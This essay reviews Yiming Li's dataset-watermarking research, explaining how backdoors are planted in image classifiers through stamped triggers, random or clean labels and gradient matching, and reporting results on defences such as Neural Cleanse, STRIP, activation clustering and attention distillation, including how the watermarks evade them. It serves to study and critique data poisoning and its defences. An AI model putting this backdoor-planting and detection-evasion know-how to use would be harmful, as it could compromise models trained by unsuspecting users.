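# Untargeted backdoor watermarks and domain watermarks: Yiming Li's work on harmless dataset protection

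## Why dataset owners used backdoors, and why that was called harmful

Dataset ownership verification means querying a machine-learning model to test whether it was trained on a particular protected dataset. Before releasing the dataset, its owner alters a small share of the examples. Any model trained on the altered data learns a peculiar behaviour, which serves as a watermark that the owner can later look for in other people's models. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one class from a fixed list (such as "cat" or "stop sign") and often give a probability for every class.

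In 2020, Yiming Li, a computer scientist who studies attacks on training data, and several coauthors proposed a scheme for protecting datasets. It used a known attack, the backdoor, which left models trained on the protected data open to manipulation. Working with two other groups of coauthors, Li then tried to fix this flaw with the untargeted backdoor watermark in 2022 and the domain watermark in 2023.

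### What the owner can see

Much public data comes with restrictions on its use. Guo, Li and colleagues point out in *Domain Watermark* (2023) that most open image datasets allow education and research but forbid commercial use without permission. Li, Yan and colleagues give an example from speech research in *CBW* (2025). The Linguistic Data Consortium distributes TIMIT, a widely used collection of recordings, under a licence that prohibits redistribution and limits non-commercial licensees to research and education.

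Suppose a company trains a model on such a dataset anyway and sells access to it without publishing the training images or code. The dataset's owner, like any other customer, can only send in a picture and get an answer back. Researchers call this black-box access. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) distinguish between models that return a probability for every class and models that return only the predicted label, which gives the owner much less information. In both cases, the owner doesn't know the model's architecture, its parameters or how the company trained it.

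Older data protection tools do not work in this situation. Encryption keeps out everyone without a key, which defeats the purpose of publishing a dataset. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training so that the model's outputs reveal almost nothing about whether any single example was in the data. The owner has no control over the company's training, and this guarantee would hide the evidence the owner needs. An ordinary digital watermark is embedded in the picture itself and would let the owner recognise a stolen picture, but the company never shows its pictures to anyone. Li and colleagues also consider "unlearnable examples", pictures with small changes that stop models from learning anything useful from them, but these would also make the dataset useless to the licensed researcher.

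From this Guo and colleagues concluded that ownership verification with backdoors was the only feasible protection for open datasets at the time, which is too strong. The survey *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kun Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods that leave the data untouched. One of them, by Maini and colleagues, compares how far the owner's training examples lie from a suspect model's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another. But an owner who can edit the data before release has an advantage, because he can decide in advance which behaviour will reveal that a model was trained on it.

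### How a backdoor gets into a model

The technique for planting such a behaviour came from research on attacks. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered outsourced training, where a customer pays a contractor to train a neural network. A dishonest contractor could return a network that performs well on everything the customer thinks to check but fails on inputs the contractor chooses.

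The attacker stamps a small mark on copies of some training images, changes their labels to the class he wants, and trains the network on these together with the ordinary images. The network learns its task from the ordinary images and learns from the stamped ones to link the mark with the attacker's class, because the mark always appears with that label in the training data. The mark is the trigger, and the learned link between trigger and class is the backdoor.

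Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, using a trigger as small as one bright pixel in a corner. In one version, they relabelled every stamped digit as the next digit up. The trained network gave the shifted answer on more than 99% of stamped test images. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a customer who measured accuracy on clean digits would have found nothing wrong.

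They then moved to photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, down from 90.0%. They also stuck a Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the picture as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

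A backdoor like this one is targeted, meaning that it sends every triggered input to one chosen class. An untargeted backdoor only has to make the model wrong, with errors spread across classes. Gu and colleagues also built something close to this by giving each stamped traffic sign a random incorrect label, which reduced accuracy on stamped signs to 1.3%. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) later wrote in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* that, to the best of their knowledge, all existing backdoor attacks were targeted. The 2017 experiment is close to a counterexample, although it had only three classes, so each sign had two possible wrong labels and the errors could not spread much.

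Backdoors also differ in whether the stamped training images keep their correct labels. BadNets is a poisoned-label attack, meaning that these images carry wrong labels. Anyone who inspects a picture of a cat labelled "dog" may suspect tampering, even if the trigger is invisible. Clean-label attacks avoid this by altering only the pixels. They are harder to carry out because a network can already learn to recognise a correctly labelled cat from the cat's own features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger.

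### From attack to proof of use

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, saw that a dataset's owner can easily carry out this attack. The owner only needs to publish the data with the stamped images already included, and doesn't need access to anyone's training process.

In their workshop paper the owner picks a trigger *t* and a target class, selects a small share of the training images, and replaces each selected image *x* with

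x′ = (1 − λ) ⊗ x + λ ⊗ t,

where ⊗ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and λ sets, for every pixel, how much of the trigger shows. Setting λ to 1 inside a small patch and 0 elsewhere gives the opaque stamp of BadNets. Setting it to 0.2 inside the patch gives a faint overlay that is easier to miss. Each altered image gets the target class as its label.

To check a suspect model, the owner takes new images from classes other than the target class and submits each one twice, with and without the trigger. If the model was trained on the protected data, the trigger should sharply raise the probability of the target class; otherwise, it should have little effect. The owner then uses a statistical test to check whether the increase is too large to be due to chance.

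The authors tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, a set of German road sign images. They altered 5% of the training images. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by less than two percentage points in every configuration. The trigger's reliability depended on its shape. An opaque black line made ResNet-18, a common network, assign 99.5% of CIFAR-10 test images and 94.7% of road signs to the target class, while a small white square did so for only 79.4% of the road signs. The ownership check still succeeded in all 100 repetitions for every watermarked model, which suggests that the trigger need not work every time for the owner to prove ownership.

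The workshop paper reported no trials on innocent models, and a detector that flagged every model would also score 100%. In the longer version, Li, Zhu and colleagues ran such trials and found that the target probability stayed almost flat when the model had not been trained on the protected data. They also raised the altered share to 10% and extended the scheme to text and to graphs (networks of linked items). The loss of accuracy was mostly small, but on one dataset of Reddit discussion graphs a model's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 45.0%.

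### What "harmless" left out

Li and colleagues listed harmlessness among the properties a dataset watermark must have, and in 2020 they said theirs had it. By their narrow definition, a watermark was harmless if models trained on the watermarked data performed about as well as models trained on the original data. In the longer version of the paper, they wrote this as BA(f) − BA(f̂) < ζ, where BA is accuracy on ordinary test images, f is a model trained on the original data, f̂ is one trained on the watermarked data, and ζ is a small tolerance.

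However, a good backdoor is designed to pass this test. Gu and colleagues had built theirs to preserve ordinary accuracy so that the victim would not notice it. Measuring accuracy on untriggered images can show that the dataset is still useful, but not that the resulting model is safe.

Li, Bai and colleagues made this objection in 2022 and withdrew the earlier verdict. They wrote that existing verification methods "introduced new security risks in DNNs [deep neural networks] trained on the protected dataset", and they blamed the targeted design, which lets anyone who learns the trigger control the model's answer.

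For example, the 2020 experiments on German road signs used class 1 as the watermark's target, and class 1 is a speed limit in that dataset's usual numbering. A manufacturer could build a driver-assistance system on the published data, and the system could read signs correctly in every acceptance test. If someone who knew about the black line then added it to the image of a stop sign, the system would most likely report a speed limit. The experiments added the trigger to image files, so they do not prove that tape on a metal sign would have the same effect, but the Post-it photograph from 2017 makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

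The owner might leak the trigger to an outsider. More simply, a user could look for it in the public dataset, where 5 or 10% of the images carry the same mark and the same label. The ownership check could also reveal it, because the owner must send triggered images to the suspect company, which can keep a copy of every query. None of these routes requires much skill. Li, Bai and colleagues did not stage an attack on a real product, and their case rests on how backdoors work. Still, I think few people in computer security would want to rely on the secrecy of a pattern that the owner has published thousands of times.

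This danger also affects people who respect the dataset's licence. A university lab that follows the licence trains on the same marked images as a company that ignores it, so its model acquires the same backdoor. Retraining the model for a new task may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored classifier of American traffic signs to Swedish ones, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

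Later researchers have largely accepted the objection. Kun Li's survey repeats it when describing the 2020 scheme. *From Compression to Accountability* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits Yiming Li with the first backdoor watermark for whole datasets, but cites the security concern as a reason to avoid backdoors in its own method.

### Yiming Li's part in both

Yiming Li is the first author of both the scheme and the criticism of it. He was at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen for the 2020 and 2022 papers, and much of his other work from that period also concerns backdoors, including a survey, a software toolbox and research on defences. By the time of the domain watermark he had moved to Zhejiang University, and *CBW* lists his affiliation as the College of Computing and Data Science at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

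Yiming Li shares first authorship of the papers on both remedies, with Yang Bai of Tencent's Zhuque security lab on the untargeted backdoor watermark and with Junfeng Guo of the University of Maryland on the domain watermark. He is also the corresponding author on the domain watermark paper. Shu-Tao Xia of Tsinghua and Bo Li of the University of Illinois coauthored both papers.

Li's own position on backdoors has varied. In 2023 he gave an invited talk, *A Blessing in Disguise*, on backdoor attacks as watermarks for dataset copyright at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In a paper at the main conference that year, he and Guo argued that backdoor watermarks "can never achieve truly harmless verification". Two years later Li and colleagues were using backdoors again, this time to protect recordings for speaker verification, which checks a caller's identity by voice.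 Their watermark makes the system accept trigger sounds as an enrolled speaker, which is a security concern if the system might protect a bank account.

### Three demands that pull apart

This dispute implies three requirements for a dataset watermark. The dataset's owner must be able to detect it only by querying a suspect model, without flagging models that were not trained on the dataset. Users of the dataset must not notice it, because an infringer who can pick out the modified images can delete them before training. It must also be safe for everyone who trains on the data, including those who never broke the licence.

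Improving one of these often makes another worse. Li and colleagues found in 2020 that the trigger worked more reliably when they altered more images or made the mark more visible, but both changes make the watermark easier to spot. Keeping the labels correct hides the watermark better but weakens the signal. Safety is the hardest to reconcile with detection, because the behaviour that the owner of a targeted backdoor uses as evidence is the same behaviour that an attacker can exploit. Li and Bai kept the model's errors but made them unpredictable. Li and Guo later stopped using errors and looked for images that only a watermarked model would classify correctly.

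## How the untargeted backdoor watermark works

Li and colleagues designed two versions of the untargeted backdoor watermark in 2022. UBW-P (P for "poisoned") gives the altered training images random labels, while UBW-C (C for "clean") keeps their correct labels. To compare either version with a targeted backdoor, they first needed a way to measure how unpredictable a model's errors are.

### Measuring the spread of errors

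They called this number the prediction dispersibility. Take all the triggered images whose true class is j, and let P(i | j) be the share of them that the model puts in class i. The entropy of these shares is

H_j = −Σ_i P(i | j) ln P(i | j),

which is zero when every image lands in the same class and largest when the classes receive equal shares. The dispersibility D_p averages this over the whole set of N images, N_j of which belong to class j:

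D_p = Σ_j (N_j / N) H_j.

Suppose a model receives 100 triggered pictures of cats. If it labels all of them dogs, the entropy of its predictions is zero, and an attacker who adds the trigger knows exactly what the model will predict. If it labels half dogs and half horses, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. With ten classes, the maximum entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of classes, which is easier to picture. It is one, two, and ten in these three cases.

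The measure counts correct predictions as one more class, so a targeted backdoor that often fails can look dispersed. If the trigger has no effect on 50 of the cats and turns the other 50 into dogs, the score is again 0.69, although the attacker can produce only one wrong answer. This weakness matters for the results below.

### UBW-P: a trigger with random labels

UBW-P is a small change to BadNets. The owner picks a tenth of the training images at random and stamps a black-and-white square on each. The owner then draws a new label for each stamped image from the full list of classes with equal probability, whereas BadNets gives them all the same target label. On a ten-class dataset, about one stamped image in ten gets its correct label by chance.

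Nothing in a stamped image helps to predict its label, so the training loss is lowest when the network gives every class about the same probability whenever the square appears. The network then outputs whichever class has a slightly higher probability than the rest. That class varies from image to image, so the errors scatter. Random guesses over ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time, close to the 92.3% that Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

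As with any poisoned-label watermark, the wrong labels may give UBW-P away.

### UBW-C: correct labels and faint changes

In UBW-C, the owner changes only the pixels, slightly and differently in each image. He has to predict what a network will learn from the altered images and adjust them until training on them has the side effect he wants.

Li and colleagues wrote this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

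maximise over θ: Σ [ L(f(G(x; θ); w\*), y) + λ H(f(G(x; θ); w\*)) ]

subject to: w\* = the parameters w that minimise Σ L(f(x; w), y) on the released dataset.

G(x; θ) is image x after an alteration described by θ. The network f returns a probability for each class, and its loss L grows as it gives less probability to the true label y. H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The outer level therefore favors alterations that make a trained network both wrong and uncertain, and λ, which Li and colleagues set to 2, controls how much the uncertainty counts. The inner level is ordinary training by whoever downloads the data. Each level depends on the other, so the owner alternates between them. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues did this five times, training for 50 epochs (passes through the data) in each round.

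Li and colleagues used two kinds of alteration. The released images have only the faint changes, with a cap on how much any pixel can change, while the images that the owner later sends to a suspect model have the visible square. To connect the two, they borrowed gradient matching from Sleeper Agent, a targeted clean-label attack. A gradient gives the direction in which a network's parameters must move to raise the loss fastest, and training moves them the opposite way. The owner tunes the faint changes so that a training step on the released images also pushes the network towards scattered errors on images with the square. The formula for this step in the conference supplement has the wrong sign, and following it literally would make images with the square easier to classify. This is presumably a slip in the write-up, since the watermark works in their experiments.

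The square never appears in the released data, so users cannot find it by searching the dataset, but the company that receives the owner's queries still sees it.

### What the theory proves

The dispersibility D_p depends on counts of final answers. A small change in the network usually leaves those counts unchanged, so D_p gives the optimiser no useful gradient. Li and colleagues therefore replaced it in the objective with two smoother quantities based on the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The sample-wise dispersibility D_s is the average entropy of the probabilities predicted for each image. The class-wise dispersibility D_c is the entropy of the predicted probabilities after averaging them over all images of a class.

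They proved that D_s ≤ D_c using Jensen's inequality. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. Applying this within each class and adding up the classes gives the result. They also state that D_s and D_c are equal only if every image in the dataset gets the same prediction, but identical predictions within each class are enough. They concluded from the inequality that the owner can raise both quantities by maximising D_s alone, which is also easier to estimate from the small batches of images that networks train on.

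The inequality is correct, but it does not bound D_p, the quantity that defines harmlessness in the paper. For example, a network with three classes could assign them probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 on every triggered image. Both D_s and D_c would then be 1.0985, just below the maximum of ln 3. Yet the network would always predict the first class, so D_p would be zero and the attacker would have a perfectly targeted backdoor. Conversely, a network that is fully confident in every prediction has a D_s of zero, even if its predictions are spread evenly over all the classes.

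An experiment supports the substitution. The measured D_p rose as λ increased, so maximising D_s seems to be a useful rule of thumb for the networks trained in the experiment, though there is no guarantee that it works for others.

### How well it worked

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on 25,000 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They compared their watermarks with several targeted backdoors, including Label-Consistent, an older clean-label attack that distorts images of the target class before stamping them. They watermarked 10% of the images, except for Label-Consistent on ImageNet, where the target class makes up only 2% of the images.

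| Training data | CIFAR-10: benign accuracy | Attack success | D_p | ImageNet subset: benign accuracy | Attack success | D_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.53% | – | – | 67.30% | – | – |
| BadNets (targeted, wrong labels) | 91.52% | 100% | 0.00 | 65.64% | 100% | 0.00 |
| UBW-P (untargeted, random labels) | 90.59% | 92.30% | 2.25 | 62.60% | 82.00% | 2.72 |
| Label-Consistent (targeted, correct labels) | 82.94% | 96.00% | 0.93 | 62.36% | 30.00% | 1.22 |
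| Sleeper Agent (targeted, correct labels) | 86.06% | 70.60% | 1.01 | 56.92% | 6.00% | 1.09 |
| UBW-C (untargeted, correct labels) | 86.99% | 89.80% | 1.26 | 59.64% | 74.00% | 2.40 |

If the logarithms are natural, UBW-P comes close to the CIFAR-10 maximum of 2.30. Its errors spread over about 9.5 effective classes, so an attacker who adds the square can barely predict the model's answer.

UBW-C's entropy of 1.26, however, corresponds to about 3.5 effective classes, compared with 2.7 for Sleeper Agent, which is meant to hit a single target. At that entropy, the most common prediction must account for at least 28% of the triggered images and could account for as many as 70%. Only about 10% of the images kept their correct class, so the most common prediction is a wrong one, and an attacker could discover it by trying the trigger a few dozen times. Li and colleagues attribute the small gap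 between the two methods to the weakness of clean-label targeted attacks, which often miss their target. That explanation is fair, but it also illustrates the measure's flaw, since Sleeper Agent still scored 1.09 on ImageNet with a success rate of only 6%.

On ImageNet, UBW-C does much better, with about 11 effective classes compared with 3 for Sleeper Agent. But its 74% attack success rate there partly reflects ordinary errors, because any wrong answer counts as a success for an untargeted watermark and the UBW-C model already misclassifies 40% of ordinary test images. Among images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, the success rate is 60%.

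The paper nevertheless concludes that neither version of the watermark can steer predictions deterministically "and therefore is harmless". The supplement says "mostly harmless" instead. The results support the claim about steering for UBW-P, but on CIFAR-10 they barely support it for UBW-C. An attacker can still use either version to cause errors, which Guo and Li treated as a harm in itself a year later.

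The older standard of harmlessness is how much accuracy a model loses on ordinary images, and by that standard both versions are worse than the BadNets watermark they were meant to replace. On CIFAR-10, BadNets lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, UBW-P by 1.9 and UBW-C by 5.5. For every licensed user, UBW-C raises the error rate on ordinary images from 7.5% to 13.0%. This may also make the watermark less stealthy, because a researcher who knows what ResNet-18 normally achieves on this dataset would wonder why accuracy was five points lower.

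Other groups have since tried the method. In *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the basic effect. Over three training runs, the untargeted watermark's success rate averaged 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 75.6% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with standard deviations below one point. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 points lower on Tiny ImageNet than with unmodified data. The paper does not report results separately for the watermark's two versions.

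UBW-P did worse on chest X-rays. *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) reports a success rate of only 22.45%, against 100% for BadNets, and attributes the low rate to UBW-P's untargeted nature in a task where each scan can have several labels. The paper's measure counts only errors towards one chosen label ("No Finding"), so a watermark designed to scatter its errors was bound to score badly. The result still points to a real limit. When a model answers yes or no for each disease, it can be wrong about each in only one way, so its errors can't be spread across several wrong answers.

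### Hiding the watermark and keeping it in the model

A company that suspects a watermark can look for it in the data before training, in the finished model, or in the queries it receives. Li and colleagues tested defences of all three kinds on CIFAR-10.

Li and his colleagues tested two filters on the dataset. Both examine how a trained network represents each training image internally and discard the images that look out of place. A tenth of the dataset was modified, so if a filter discarded images at random, about 10% of those it discarded would be modified. With spectral signatures, the share was about the same, at 11.0% for UBW-P and 9.4% for UBW-C. Activation clustering, which groups images by their internal representation, reached 52.6% for UBW-P and 20.5% for UBW-C. The researchers concluded that the filters failed "to some extent". This understates the result for UBW-P, where activation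 clustering did five times better than chance and so clearly picked up the watermark. The figures do not show how many modified images remained in the dataset, so it is unclear whether filtering would have let an infringer avoid detection.

UBW-P can also use WaNet, which bends the image almost imperceptibly, instead of the visible square. This change lowered the success rate from 92.3% to 73.0%, and the altered images still had wrong labels.

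Neural Cleanse examines the trained model. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that would make the model assign every image to that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. Neural Cleanse reconstructed the BadNets square fairly well but produced meaningless patterns for UBW-P and UBW-C. Having no target helps the watermark evade this search, which looks for a link between a pattern and a single class that the untargeted watermark never creates.

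STRIP screens incoming queries by blending each picture with various others and checking whether the model's answer changes. A targeted trigger keeps forcing the same answer, so the entropy of the predictions is very low, averaging 0.009 for BadNets against 1.54 for UBW-P and 1.20 for UBW-C. STRIP would therefore let the owner's UBW queries through. But the experiments used only STRIP's default settings, and a company that knew about UBW-P could look for unusually uncertain answers instead.

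The evidence that the watermark resists removal from a trained model is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked models for 100 epochs on a tenth of the clean training images, and more than 55% of triggered images still produced errors. But they froze all the convolutional layers, which make up nearly all of ResNet-18, so most of the network could not change. They also pruned up to 98% of the channels in the last convolutional layer, and the watermark's success rate stayed above 50%, but at high pruning rates the model's ordinary accuracy had already collapsed. A ten-class model that guesses at random is wrong 90% of the time with or without a trigger, so a high success rate at that point doesn't show that the watermark survived. The same effect probably explains why UBW-C's success rate rose for a while as pruning increased, which Li and colleagues found puzzling.

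Neural attention distillation (NAD) weakened UBW-C more. This defence fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to attend to the same parts of each image as the copy. It cut UBW-C's success from 89.8% to 36.0%. Little of the watermark was left, because the repaired model also misclassified 23% of ordinary images. Using NAD would lower the accuracy of the infringer's model by about ten points. Under the same treatment, UBW-P's success rose to 99.4%, while the model's accuracy dropped to 68%.

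### How dependable UBW-C is

Li and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that UBW-C's performance is "not very stable across different random seeds". Two runs that differ only in their random starting point can give quite different watermarks. The paper gives no error bars, for lack of time and computing power, so the gap on CIFAR-10 between UBW-C (1.26) and Sleeper Agent (1.01) could be partly due to chance.

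Other experiments in the supplement strengthen that suspicion. With a different trigger pattern, UBW-C's dispersibility on CIFAR-10 was 1.01, the same as Sleeper Agent's in the main comparison. As the square grew from 4 to 12 pixels in steps of two, the dispersibility varied between 1.10 and 1.79 with no clear trend. A 2-pixel square hardly worked, with a success rate of 4.4%.

UBW-C's headline success rate also depends on restricting the trigger to a single source class. Li and his co-authors optimised UBW-C for pictures of that class and tested it on them. When they optimised it for all classes at once, success fell from 89.8% to 58.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.0% to 42.0% on ImageNet. They attribute the drop to the gradients from many classes being too noisy to match. The restriction is acceptable for a dataset owner, who chooses which pictures to send to a suspect model.

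A dataset owner cannot choose the network that an infringer will train, but UBW-C computes its faint changes for a particular network. Data prepared with ResNet-18 still produced success rates between 74% and 79% in three other networks, the larger ResNet-34 and two from the older VGG family. Anyone repeating these experiments should use the current code, because Li and colleagues corrected an error in the public version of UBW-C in March 2024. They said the error was introduced after the paper was finished and did not affect its results.

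## How the domain watermark works

A year after the untargeted backdoor watermark, Guo and colleagues argued that spreading a model's errors across classes could not make a backdoor harmless. A dataset owner can recognise a watermarked model only if it classifies some images differently from a benign model (one trained on unaltered data). Backdoor watermarks use easy images for this test, such as a clear photograph of a cat with a small square added in the corner as the trigger. A benign model classifies the image correctly, so a watermarked model can differ only by misclassifying it. Every backdoor watermark, targeted or not, therefore depends on an error that anyone who knows the trigger can cause.

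It is debatable how much the errors caused by backdoor watermarks matter, and Guo and colleagues concede that random ones may be "less harmful". Someone who can edit an image can often fool an ordinary network too, by computing a small change that exploits its weaknesses. A backdoor makes this computation unnecessary because the same square works on nearly every picture, but the paper doesn't compare the two dangers. Zhu, Han and Yang (2025), in *HoneyImage*, also object to backdoor watermarks because the errors can hurt legitimate users, and Guo, Guo and colleagues, in *AUDIO WATERMARK*, propose a "harmless" alternative for voice recordings.

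With a domain watermark, the owner prepares the dataset so that a model trained on it correctly classifies strange-looking pictures that benign models get wrong, whereas a backdoor watermark trains the model to make mistakes. The owner then queries the suspect model with these pictures. If the secret leaks, an outsider should only be able to use it to get correct answers on such pictures.

### Finding a style that ordinary models misread

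A domain is a group of images that share a look, such as photographs or pencil sketches. Networks trained on one domain often do badly on another. The dataset owner needs a transformation G that changes the look of a picture x but keeps its true class. A benign model should classify x well and G(x) badly. Guo and colleagues call the resulting style a hardly-generalized domain. A dataset carries a domain watermark if models trained on it reach a required accuracy on ordinary pictures and do almost as well on the transformed ones.

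G is a small network with four parallel branches. Each branch filters the picture at a different scale, shifts and rescales the result by learned amounts, and turns it back into an image. G then mixes the four images using random weights. The owner trains it against a second network, f, which tries to cope with the new style:

minimise over θ: I(z; ẑ) + λ₁ L_c(z, ẑ)

subject to: w\* = the parameters w that minimise L(f(G(x; θ); w), y) + L(f(x; w), y) − λ₂ I(z; ẑ).

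Here θ stands for the learned settings of G, and z and ẑ are the internal features that f computes from the original and transformed pictures. Their mutual information, I, measures how much we can learn about one from the other. Lowering it pushes G to produce pictures that f represents quite differently from the originals.

On its own, that term would reward turning every picture into noise. The second term, L_c, counters this by comparing the features of original and transformed pictures within each class, and it grows as the two sets differ more. The features of transformed cat pictures should therefore stay close to those of the original cat pictures on average, even though the link between each picture and its transformed version weakens.

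The lower line trains f, G's opponent. L is again the classification loss, so f learns to label both kinds of picture correctly, and the last term rewards it for finding features that they share. G must therefore find a style that stays difficult for f even as f learns it. Guo and colleagues alternate between the two lines for 100 iterations, with λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 1.

The theory supports this method only loosely. The paper cites a bound in which the error on a new style is *at most* a sum that grows as the mutual information falls. A higher upper limit does not force the error itself to rise, so the bound can't guarantee that a hard style exists for every network, although an appendix claims it does. Mutual information is also too difficult to compute here, so the paper replaces it with an estimate of an upper limit on it. That makes sense when G is trained to lower mutual information, but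 when f is trained to raise it, a higher upper limit need not mean more mutual information.

The measured accuracies are better evidence. Benign models correctly classified only 13.1% of the transformed pictures on CIFAR-10 and 9.5% on STL-10, two sets of photographs with ten classes each, where guessing would give 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they classified 6.0% correctly.

Whether the pictures keep their class is less certain. L_c compares features inside a network, and the paper reports no test of whether people can still name what the pictures show. If they can't, the "correct" answer is just the label the owner copied from the original picture.

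### Teaching the style without showing it

The simplest way to teach a model the style would be to put some transformed pictures, correctly labelled, into the dataset. But they look so different from the rest that an infringer could find and delete them. Guo and colleagues instead add a faint change δ to each selected training image and leave its label alone. No pixel value may move by more than 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They choose the changes by solving another two-level problem:

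minimise over δ: E_T[L(f(x̂; w(δ)), y)] − λ₃ min{E_T̄[L(f(x̄; w(δ)), y)], λ₄}

subject to: w(δ) = the parameters w that minimise the average loss on the modified images plus the average loss on the untouched ones.

The constraint again stands for ordinary training. E means an average, T is the secret style, and x̂ is a picture in that style, so the first term of the objective is the trained network's average loss on the verification images. The owner wants this loss to be low.

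T̄ stands for other strange styles, and x̄ is a picture in one of them. Without the second term, the changes might train the network to classify strangely styled pictures in general, and its success on the owner's style would no longer be evidence that this particular dataset was used. The minus sign favours a high loss on the other styles. The cap λ₄ is the loss that a benign network has on them, so the owner gains nothing by making the watermarked network worse than that. Guo and colleagues set λ₃ to 0.3 and produced the other styles by changing the random weights with which G mixes its four branches. Three of these styles were enough to limit the network's success on further styles that were not used in the optimisation.

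The faint changes contain no visible copy of the style. The owner computes them by gradient matching, as for UBW-C, but matches the training step to the objective above. Guo and colleagues prove a theorem about learning a new style from a mixture of data, but it assumes that some training images belong to that style. The released dataset has no such images, so the evidence that the faint changes work comes from experiments.

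The penalty on other styles seems to work, since the watermarked models learned the owner's style without becoming good at other strange styles. However, two of the three became slightly worse at those other styles than the benign models. Their accuracy was 10.3% against 15.1% on CIFAR-10, and 11.6% against 16.0% on STL-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the watermarked model was more accurate, at 15.4% against 12.6%.

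### Counting the harm

To compare watermarks, Guo and colleagues defined a harmful degree H, the share of the N verification images that a watermarked model Ĉ misclassifies:

H = (1/N) Σ 1{Ĉ(x̂_i) ≠ y_i}.

The symbol 1{…} equals one when the condition in braces is true and zero otherwise, and y_i is the true class. Some verification images would fool any model, so a relative version subtracts the errors of a benign model C:

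Ĥ = H − (1/N) Σ 1{C(x̂_i) ≠ y_i}.

One copy of the definition has Ĉ in both sums, which would make Ĥ zero for every watermark, so the second sum must refer to the benign model.

On CIFAR-10, the model with the domain watermark got 90.45% of the verification images right, so its H is about 0.10. The benign model got 13.1% right, so its H is 0.869. The difference is 0.0955 − 0.869, or about −0.77. A negative value means the watermarked model makes fewer mistakes on these images than the benign one.

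| Training data | CIFAR-10: benign accuracy | H | Ĥ | Tiny ImageNet: benign accuracy | H | Ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.89% | – | – | 60.13% | – | – |
| BadNets | 91.54% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 60.02% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| UBW-P | 91.47% | 0.85 | 0.76 | 56.14% | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| UBW-C | 86.32% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 51.79% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Domain watermark | 90.86% | 0.10 | −0.77 | 59.10% | 0.42 | −0.52 |

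On STL-10, the domain watermark scored 0.18 and −0.73, against 0.80 and 0.64 for UBW-P.

Ĥ is a fairer measure than H for Tiny ImageNet, because H mixes the effect of the watermark with the general difficulty of the task. H is 0.42, which looks high for a watermark that its designers call truly harmless, but the same model also misclassifies 41% of ordinary test pictures, so it handles the strange style about as well as ordinary ones.

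Neither number is independent evidence of harmlessness, because each follows from how the design defines success. A domain watermark succeeds when the model answers correctly, so its harmful degree (H) is one minus its verification success rate, the share of verification images that get the answer the owner expects. An untargeted backdoor succeeds when the model answers wrongly, so its H equals its success rate. Making a watermark more effective therefore lowers H if it is a domain watermark and raises H if it is a backdoor.

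H also doesn't measure how dangerous an error is. UBW-P scores better than BadNets only because its trigger fails more often. UBW-P was designed to make the wrong answers unpredictable, but H doesn't account for that. The domain watermark's negative Ĥ reflects an improvement on artificial pictures that a normal user will probably never submit. A fuller test of harm would also use other inputs, such as ordinary test pictures with the faint changes from the training images added, but the paper doesn't report one.

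Accuracy on ordinary pictures is a more useful check, and the domain watermark does well on it. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 1.03 percentage points, far less than UBW-C's 5.6, though BadNets and UBW-P each lowered it by less than half a point. On Tiny ImageNet, the drop was also 1.03 points, compared with 4.0 for UBW-P and 8.3 for UBW-C. The drop on STL-10 was again exactly 1.03 points, an odd coincidence across three datasets and several networks that the paper doesn't comment on.

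Independent results are similar. In their study of evasion, Zhu and colleagues measured 94.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the domain watermark and 94.83% with unmodified data, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 68.55% and 69.15%.

### A possible hidden backdoor

In an appendix, Guo and colleagues say they selected samples "from a specific class" and set that class as the "target label" to make the optimisation more effective. This choice raises a doubt about what the model has learned. They don't specify whether it applies to the modified images, the verification images or both.

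Suppose it refers to both, and the class is "airplane". A network could learn to recognise airplanes in the strange style, or it could learn the shortcut that anything in that style is an airplane. Either way, it would pass the owner's check and score a low harmful degree, because every verification image shows an airplane. But the shortcut would be a targeted backdoor, because an attacker could apply the style to a picture of a truck and make the model classify it as an airplane.

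The verification images probably came from one class. The ownership test used 100 images, and for Tiny ImageNet the authors added 50 training images because the validation set has only 50 per class. They would not have needed the extra images if they had used all 200 classes. The authors also name class 0 as the target in two other experiments.

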